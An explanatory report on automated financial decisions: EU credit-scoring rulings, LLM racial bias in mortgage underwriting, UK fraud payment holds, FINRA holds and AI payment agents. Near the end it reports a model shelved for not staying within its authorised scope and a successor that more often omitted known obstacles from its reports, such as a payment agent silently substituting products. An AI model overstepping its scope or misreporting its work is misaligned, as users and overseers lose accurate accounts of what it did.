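Two important European cases on credit scores have dealt with who makes the decision and what they must explain. In one, a lender refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

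EU data-protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that machines make alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether SCHUFA's score was such a decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) works through three conditions:

1. **There is a decision.** The court read this broadly enough to include calculating someone's probability of repaying.
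2. **It is based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. **It has legal or similarly significant effects.** The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

A score counts as the decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have no way to get an explanation. SCHUFA wouldn't have to give one because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

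Such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The person must at least be able to have a human intervene, to give her own view and to contest the result. According to Michalsons, the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law allows this kind of scoring.

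The court didn't specify how heavily a lender has to rely on a score for the score to play the determining role. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with low scores. The first refuses 980 of them, and an employee signs every letter. The second also looks at income and savings, and refuses 600. The score clearly plays the determining role at the first bank, despite the signatures, but probably doesn't at the second. Counting how often staff depart from a score is a better test than asking whether a person was involved.

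### What explanation a person is owed

The second case began when an Austrian mobile-phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated that her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. An explanation of how far different data would have changed the result could be suitable.

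A company can't withhold information simply by claiming it is a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against those of the person asking and decides how much that person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that put trade secrets first as a general rule.

### Why a list of reasons may not help

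Regulation B requires American lenders to give applicants the specific main reasons for refusing credit, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons. But according to the official commentary, lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant's residence was too short.

Tom's notice might list a missed payment, the share of his available credit that he uses and the length of his credit history. All three are accurate. He has two cards, each with a $5,000 limit, and owes $3,200 on one and $1,800 on the other. After reading the notice, he pays off the $1,800.

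| What Tom does next | Share of credit in use | Probability of default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both cards | 32% | 4.9% | Approved |
| Closes the card he has paid off | 64% | 8.9% | Refused |

Closing the card halves his available credit and worsens his score, even though it seems responsible. The notice listed the factor that mattered but not what he could do about it. To give the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, the bank could write, "We would have approved you if you had been using 32% of your available credit or less, with everything else unchanged." Even this would apply only to that bank's model, which the bank may have changed by the time he applies again.

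The Path to Apple Card programme, which began in June 2020, came closer to giving useful advice. Goldman Sachs invited some refused applicants to follow steps such as reducing their card debt and clearing overdue payments, and promised approval if they completed them. By March 2021 more than 70,000 people had enrolled, and nearly 5,000 had received approval.

Explanations can also expose wrong data. In a 2013 study, the Federal Trade Commission found that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to make borrowing more expensive. If Tom had in fact never missed a payment, correcting his record would cut his predicted probability of default from 6.9% to 2.9% without his paying off any debt.

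### Language models as mortgage underwriters

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, real mortgage applications in which they varied the applicant's race and credit score. The model recommended approving Black applicants with average scores 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was 13.3 points for applicants with low scores.

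Bowen and colleagues first calculated that a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. Their 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gives about 52 points, although the approval gaps are the same. The conversion into credit-score points therefore seems less reliable than the gaps.

When the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias", the approval gap between Black and white applicants disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. The revised paper also reported gaps when only names or cities signalled race, and similar patterns across eight models. Real Black and white borrowers had similar rates of late payment, so charging Black applicants higher interest didn't seem to make commercial sense.

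*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested five open models. Racial gaps in the interest rates they suggested were generally smaller when the application contained more financial information. Even so, four of the five had a larger gap than an earlier study had found among comparable real borrowers.

Some later tests found no clear bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment from Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), in which applications for jobs, loans and medical care differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Switching between rating and ranking applicants changed the results about as much as changing the names did, so a bank should test a model in the format it will use.

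A model can also approve two groups at similar rates while distinguishing between them internally. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. The model approved 409 applications with white names and 407 with Black names. But its internal calculations distinguished the two groups, and the difference grew through most of the model's layers before almost disappearing in the last one.

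The researchers increased this difference to test whether it could affect decisions. They took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed the model's internal state towards the average for Black names. At the strongest setting, the model refused nearly all of them. Pushing the state the other way for refused applications with Black names had little effect. In another model, Qwen2.5, applications with Black names were more sensitive.

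The strongest push was 40 times the normal difference, so this experiment shows that race could affect Gemma's decisions, not that it usually does. But the researchers also produced a racial gap by rewriting the model's instructions, without explicitly asking for bias. Banks would therefore need to retest a model whenever they change its instructions.

Language models usually predict default from tables of numbers less well than ordinary credit models do. They are more useful to lenders for handling documents, and some firms already use them to assist loan officers. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this kind of mortgage work. The best scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. The models also showed bias in whom they perceived as foreign when applicants had non-English names. A method that adjusts for the model's confidence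 raised the best score to 83.6% and reduced the bias.

Bias can also favor minority applicants. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for minority applicants about six percentage points more often than for otherwise identical majority applicants. Ethnicity appeared in only 1.7% of its reasoning. In one pair of applications for a motorcycle loan, it treated the applicant's stated income as doubtful for one ethnicity but not for the other, although the figures were identical. If a bank copied that reasoning into a refusal letter, the applicant would try to prove his income without learning that his ethnicity had affected the decision.

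## Bank systems that stop payments, and software agents that make them

Fraud software scores each payment for signs of fraud. A high score can lead the bank to warn the customer, hold the payment or refuse it, so the software affects whether customers can use money they already have. Like the credit model, which affects whether a bank will lend to someone, it is an implicit ethical agent.

*Authorised push payment* (APP) scams are especially hard to stop because a fraudster tricks someone into sending the money herself. She uses her own phone and password, so the payment passes the usual identity checks.

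### One payment, from score to phone call

Margaret, an invented customer, is 78. A man phones her, claims to work for her bank's security team and tells her that thieves are emptying her account. He persuades her to move £9,000 to a "safe account" that he controls.

The bank's software compares the transfer with earlier payments. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so the odds of fraud start at 1 to 999. For each warning sign, the software multiplies the odds by how many times more common that sign is in fraudulent payments than in honest ones. (All these figures are invented.)

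| Warning sign | Multiplies the odds by | Probability of fraud so far |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.1% |
| She has never paid this account before | 10 | 1.0% |
| The amount is far above her usual payments | 8 | 7.4% |
| She is on a phone call while using the app | 5 | 28.6% |
| The receiving account is three weeks old | 6 | 70.6% |

No single sign comes close to proving fraud, but together they make it likely. The multiplication assumes that the signs are independent, which isn't quite true. People who buy a car, for example, often make a large payment to someone they have never paid before. A model trained on past payments has to allow for signs that tend to occur together.

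This bank shows a warning when the probability is above 5% and holds the payment when it is above 50%. It warns Margaret that criminals often ask people to move money to a "safe account". But the man has told her to expect this message and ignore it, so she confirms the payment. The bank then holds it.

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have had up to four business days to investigate such a payment. Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's financial regulator, Margaret's bank has these deadlines:

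- **By the end of Tuesday**, it must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than Margaret. It must also tell her about the delay, the reason for it and anything it needs from her.
- **By the end of Friday**, it must send the payment or refuse it.

The bank may use this time only to find out whether it should make the payment, for instance by contacting Margaret, the police or the receiving bank. If it learns on Tuesday that the payment is legitimate, it can't wait until Friday to make it. Meanwhile the £9,000 stays in her account and earns interest, but she can't spend it.

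A bank employee phones Margaret, explains that the receiving account is new, and asks who told her to move the money. If she describes the call from the "security team", the bank refuses the payment. If she is paying a roofer with a new business account, and she can describe the work, the bank releases the payment. The FCA thinks banks will probably need staff who can talk to customers in real time, by phone or in a branch.

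The conversation is harder if Margaret trusts the man more than the bank. Some firms told the FCA that a customer in this position may pay through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA therefore confirmed that a bank may also try to talk her out of the payment. According to EMM Legal, the minister who announced the new power wanted to give banks time to "break the fraudster’s spell".

### The arithmetic of rare events

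In the earlier example of a bank's payments, 1% were fraudulent and 40% of the software's alarms were right. When fraud is rarer, a smaller share of the alarms are right. In another invented example, 1,000 of one million payments are fraudulent. A system that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments stops 900 frauds and 9,990 honest payments, so about 8% of its alarms are right.

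A bank can make its alarms more reliable by raising the score that triggers them, but it then misses more fraud:

| Score needed for an alarm | Frauds stopped | Honest payments stopped | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Medium | 600 | 999 | 38% |
| High | 300 | 100 | 75% |

If the bank uses the low score and staff spend 15 minutes on each alarm, they will spend about 2,700 hours on calls, or three hours for every fraud they stop. Eleven of every twelve people they call will be making legitimate payments. This is a good reason to use the low score only for on-screen warnings and the high one for holds. But if customers see a warning on almost every large payment, they will probably stop reading it.

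Published figures suggest that real scams are much rarer than one payment in 1,000. The Paypers reports that customers made 269,000 claims under the UK's refund scheme for these scams in the year to September 2025, of which about 188,000 were eligible. If banks sent five billion payments that year (a round number for illustration) and each eligible claim involved one payment, about one payment in 27,000 would be fraudulent. A system that caught 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would stop 50 million honest payments, and only about one alarm in 300 would be correct. A usable system would have to wrongly flag far fewer than 1% of honest payments.

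The FCA warns banks not to treat a payment as suspicious just because it is unusual. Even people with very regular habits sometimes pay for a funeral or help a grandchild with a deposit. In the FCA's view, an unusual payment justifies only further enquiry. "Reasonable grounds" requires a factual basis and more than speculation, but not knowledge. The FCA sets no minimum probability, but it would be hard to argue that an alarm that is right once in 300 times meets this test on its own.

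The FCA's draft guidance listed types of fraud and risk factors, but most firms that commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or remove it. They argued that fraudsters change their methods and that banks might feel pressure to delay any payment that showed a listed factor. Others wanted to keep the list because they thought it would protect legitimate payments from delay. The FCA removed it, which makes it easier for banks to adapt to new kinds of fraud but harder for a customer to show that her bank delayed her payment without good reason.

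### When a competent adult wants to pay

A bank that stops Margaret's payment overrides her instructions. The conflict resembles the one over a patient who refuses medicine, except that Margaret is acting on a lie. She wants to keep her savings safe, and the payment would put them at risk.

John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, Mill thought others could hold him back without really limiting his freedom, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought they should warn him and let him decide.

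A short hold fits Mill's argument well because it gives the bank time to tell Margaret what it knows before she decides. A refusal after that conversation is harder to defend, at least when the facts are uncertain. Suppose a widower wants to send £2,000 to a woman he met online and has never seen. The bank thinks she is probably a fraudster. He agrees that she might be, but says he can afford to lose the money and would rather take the chance. He understands the risk, so by Mill's standard the bank should let him pay.

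This argument is weaker for someone who can no longer weigh the risk because of dementia, or who is too frightened of a fraudster to think clearly. A phone call may not reveal either problem. Fraudsters also coach their victims, so a customer who answers calmly and sensibly may be repeating what the fraudster told her to say.

### Holds for older investors in the United States

The UK delay applies to customers of any age, while the American rule on investment accounts depends partly on age. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms, lets them hold money under Rule 2165 when they reasonably believe that someone is financially exploiting a "specified adult". According to InvestmentNews' *FINRA eyes fraud 'speed bump' rule doubling hold to 10 business days*, the term covers anyone aged 65 or over and any younger adult whom the firm reasonably believes to have an impairment.

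The holds can last up to 55 business days, or eleven weeks. According to JD Supra, a firm has 15 business days at first, another 10 if it needs them, and 30 more if it has reported the case to a state regulator, a state agency or a court. FINRA added the last 30 days in 2022 and also let firms hold sales and purchases of investments, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Expands Firms' Power to Curb Senior Exploitation* (2022). Before that, firms could hold only money or investments leaving the account.

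In January 2026 FINRA suggested raising the limit to 145 business days, or about six and a half months. The trade body SIFMA (2026) supported this because it thought investigations needed the time. Another industry group, the ASA, objected to "months-long freezes" for investors who had done nothing wrong.

FINRA filed its formal proposal with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government regulator, on 13 August 2026. The proposal would allow longer holds under Rule 2165 only in limited circumstances where the authorities need more time. It would also add Rule 2166, which would let firms delay a payment or trade by up to 10 business days for a customer of any age.

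| | Who it covers | Longest hold |
|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Customers of any age | 4 business days |
| FINRA Rule 2165 before the August proposal | People aged 65 or over, and adults with an impairment | 55 business days |
| Proposed FINRA Rule 2166 | Customers of any age | 10 business days |

Long holds make some sense when a relative or carer may be exploiting the customer, because investigators may have to interview several people and get a court to act, whereas a deceived customer can often change her mind after one phone call. But an eleven-week hold can do serious harm if a competent 70-year-old needs the money for a care-home bill or a house purchase. Age is a crude proxy for vulnerability, because most people of 65 can manage their own money. A short delay for everyone, with a longer one only when there is evidence about the particular person, would be easier to justify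 than a long delay based mainly on age.

### How refunds change the bank's incentives

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim (Frontier Economics, *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies*, 2026). Banks can charge a fee of £50 or £100, unless the customer is vulnerable (Which?, *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*). Banks can reject a claim if the customer took part in the fraud or was particularly careless. The scheme doesn't cover card payments, international transfers or cryptocurrency purchases.

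The duty gives banks a reason to prevent scams, but also a reason to hold too many payments. If a bank delays an honest payment, it owes the customer only the interest and charges that the delay directly causes, such as a late fee. Suppose Margaret really was paying a roofer, and he gave her slot to someone else because the money didn't arrive. Her bank would not have to compensate her for the extra month that her roof leaked.

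The sending and receiving banks split each refund equally, so missing the scam would cost Margaret's bank about £4,500. Suppose a mistaken hold costs it £15 in staff time and late fees. On cost alone, the bank would do better to hold her payment whenever the probability of fraud is above about one in 300:

15 / 4,500 ≈ 0.0033

At that probability, 299 of every 300 customers whose payments the bank held would be honest. The FCA's requirement for reasonable grounds matters because the bank's own costs wouldn't stop it from holding far too many payments. Banks do have other reasons for restraint, since customers may leave if their payments keep being held.

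### What the figures show

According to Which?, the consultants Frontier Economics estimated that mandatory refunds reduced losses to APP scams by £73 million a year and the number of scams by nearly 35,000. The refund rate is now 65%, up from 54%, and 97% for claims that the scheme covers. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), reports that victims got back 88% of the money lost, or £316 million, over the scheme's first 18 months. The figures differ partly because Frontier classifies cases by the date of the scam payment, while the PSR counts claims closed in the period and excludes cases outside the scheme.

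These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much the longer holds helped, because banks gained the power to hold payments longer in the same month that the refund duty began. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the duty gave firms a stronger incentive to invest in fraud prevention, so some of the benefit may have come from better software or warnings.

One objection to refunds was that people would take less care if they knew the bank would pay. The PSR found no indication that customers had become significantly less cautious.

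Refund figures measure only one side of the trade-off, because they don't count honest payments that banks held. Early in the scheme, the Financial Ombudsman Service and the FCA told the PSR that neither had seen a surge in complaints about refunds. Those complaints also leave out honest payments that were delayed, such as a customer's payment to a roofer that arrived four days late.

The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each delay, how long it lasted, the value of the payment, whether they completed or refused it, and whether they had identified the customer as vulnerable. Banks can't count their mistakes directly from these records, because a completed payment may have gone to a fraudster at the customer's insistence, and a refused payment may have been an honest one that the customer gave up on. To measure wrongful delays, banks would have to follow up both groups some months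 later and check which of the completed payments led to a fraud claim. Some firms asked the FCA to collect figures on true and false positives, and the FCA planned to see what data banks held before it designed permanent reporting rules.

### Who runs payment agents in late 2026

Fraud software decides whether to stop a person's payment. A payment agent is software, usually built on a language model, that makes payments on a person's behalf. In late 2026, the best-known agents come from technology companies, and the card networks provide ways for these agents to pay.

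OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. At first, only US subscribers to OpenAI's Pro plan can use it, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Mastercard has its own system, Agent Pay, which Shopify's checkout uses. Visa is testing agent payments with more than 140 participants, according to a company announcement in *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* (Business News This Week).

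Banks mostly approve or decline card charges made by software agents as they would any others, but some are starting to test agent payments from bank accounts. In Thailand, Krungthai Bank and Mastercard have worked on a proof of concept in which an agent shops and pays directly from the customer's account.

Few people seem to use these systems so far. In The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*, Mastercard's chief executive says that the market is in its "early days" and that volumes are not yet significant. More than half of shoppers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy something on its own, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Gives Bank Accounts a Bigger Role in AI Shopping* (2026).

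### How a customer's authority is recorded and limited

A woman asks her agent to buy ink for her printer. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes what happens next:

1. The agent finds a cartridge and shows her the item, the total and the card it will charge.
2. She approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, and the system records what she authorised.
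3. The card network issues a token, a substitute for her card with its own number, security code and expiry date.
4. The agent pays with the token. Neither the agent nor the shop sees her real card number.

The token protects her if the shop loses its customers' data or if someone tricks the agent into revealing payment details. An earlier OpenAI protocol, described in the *Delegated Payment Spec*, limited each token to one use, a maximum amount and an expiry date. Like a cash machine's daily limit, these controls work whether or not the agent understands what it is doing.

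The approval step is the weak point, because the customer has to notice on a small screen if the agent has chosen a cartridge that doesn't fit. Someone who has approved 50 correct purchases may scan her finger without reading the 51st, which is another example of automation bias.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product type and time. A user might allow up to $60 a month for printer supplies. The software could easily enforce the $60 limit, but the agent could still spend all of it on the wrong cartridges. Limits restrict how much money the user can lose to a misunderstanding, but avoiding the misunderstanding depends on the agent's model.

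Mastercard and Google are developing Verifiable Intent, a system that would keep a tamper-resistant record of the customer's instructions, so that someone could compare what she asked for with what the agent bought. But if she has used two printers, a record of "get the usual ink" may not show which ink she meant. There is also no single standard yet for recording an agent's authority, although about two dozen firms joined a group in August 2026 to develop common methods (Adams, 2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*).

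How well agents keep to their instructions is a practical concern. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often omitted known obstacles from its reports. A payment agent that did this might buy a substitute product without mentioning that the requested one was out of stock, so its owner needs a record that doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

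### Who pays for an agent's mistake

If the ink arrives damaged, the customer can use her card's normal protections, which ChatGPT Wallet preserves for eligible disputes. If the agent picked the wrong cartridge and she approved it, she will probably have to rely on the shop's returns policy, because the record shows she agreed to buy what the shop delivered.

Advance approval makes it much harder to decide who should pay for a mistake. Suppose the agent buys the wrong ink twice, each time within her limits. She authorised the agent but never saw the purchases. The shop sent what the agent ordered, and the card network processed a valid token. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) indicates that firms still dispute who should pay when an authorised agent makes a wrong business payment.

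Under OpenAI's earlier protocol, the shop and its payment provider still handle refunds and chargebacks (reversed card payments). This is convenient for the customer, who already knows how to return things, but the shop may have to pay for an error made by someone else's software.

There is a good argument for making the company that runs the agent pay when the agent misreads a clear instruction. The company can see the same mistake across thousands of customers and correct the model, whereas one customer can only complain about her own purchase. The UK's refund duty is some evidence that firms work harder to prevent losses they have to cover. The company could fairly object to paying when instructions were vague or customers changed their minds, so the rule would need a reliable record of what each customer asked for.

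A fake shop might deceive a software agent without contacting the agent's owner. The UK refund scheme doesn't cover card payments. If the agent paid from a bank account, it is unclear whether rules written for people who are tricked into paying would cover someone whose software was tricked.

### When fraud software stops an honest agent

Fraud-detection software may also mistake agents for fraudsters. An agent can visit an unfamiliar shop, fill in the forms within seconds and pay with a card number that the shop has never seen. *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) warns that shops' fraud filters may still block such purchases. OpenAI is working with fraud-prevention companies and payment providers so that their systems can recognise genuine agents, and it advises shops to accept digitally signed requests.

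The signature shows which agent made the request, but not whether its owner has fallen for a scam. If Margaret's caller persuaded her to have an agent move the £9,000, the bank could no longer use the phone call during her banking session as a warning sign, because there would be no session. The bank would miss the fraud if it trusted every signed request, but it would stop many honest payments if it distrusted all agents.

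The FCA already has a sensible rule for payments a customer makes through a separate licensed payment service. Her bank should treat the order like one she made directly, unless it has objective evidence for treating it differently. Banks could apply the same rule to payments made by agents, and ask for the customer's recorded instruction when a payment looks suspicious. Margaret's bank would learn far more from "Move my savings to the safe account the security team gave me" than from the amount and the account number. She would have to accept that her bank could sometimes read what she says to her agent, so the bank should see only the instruction behind the payment it is investigating.
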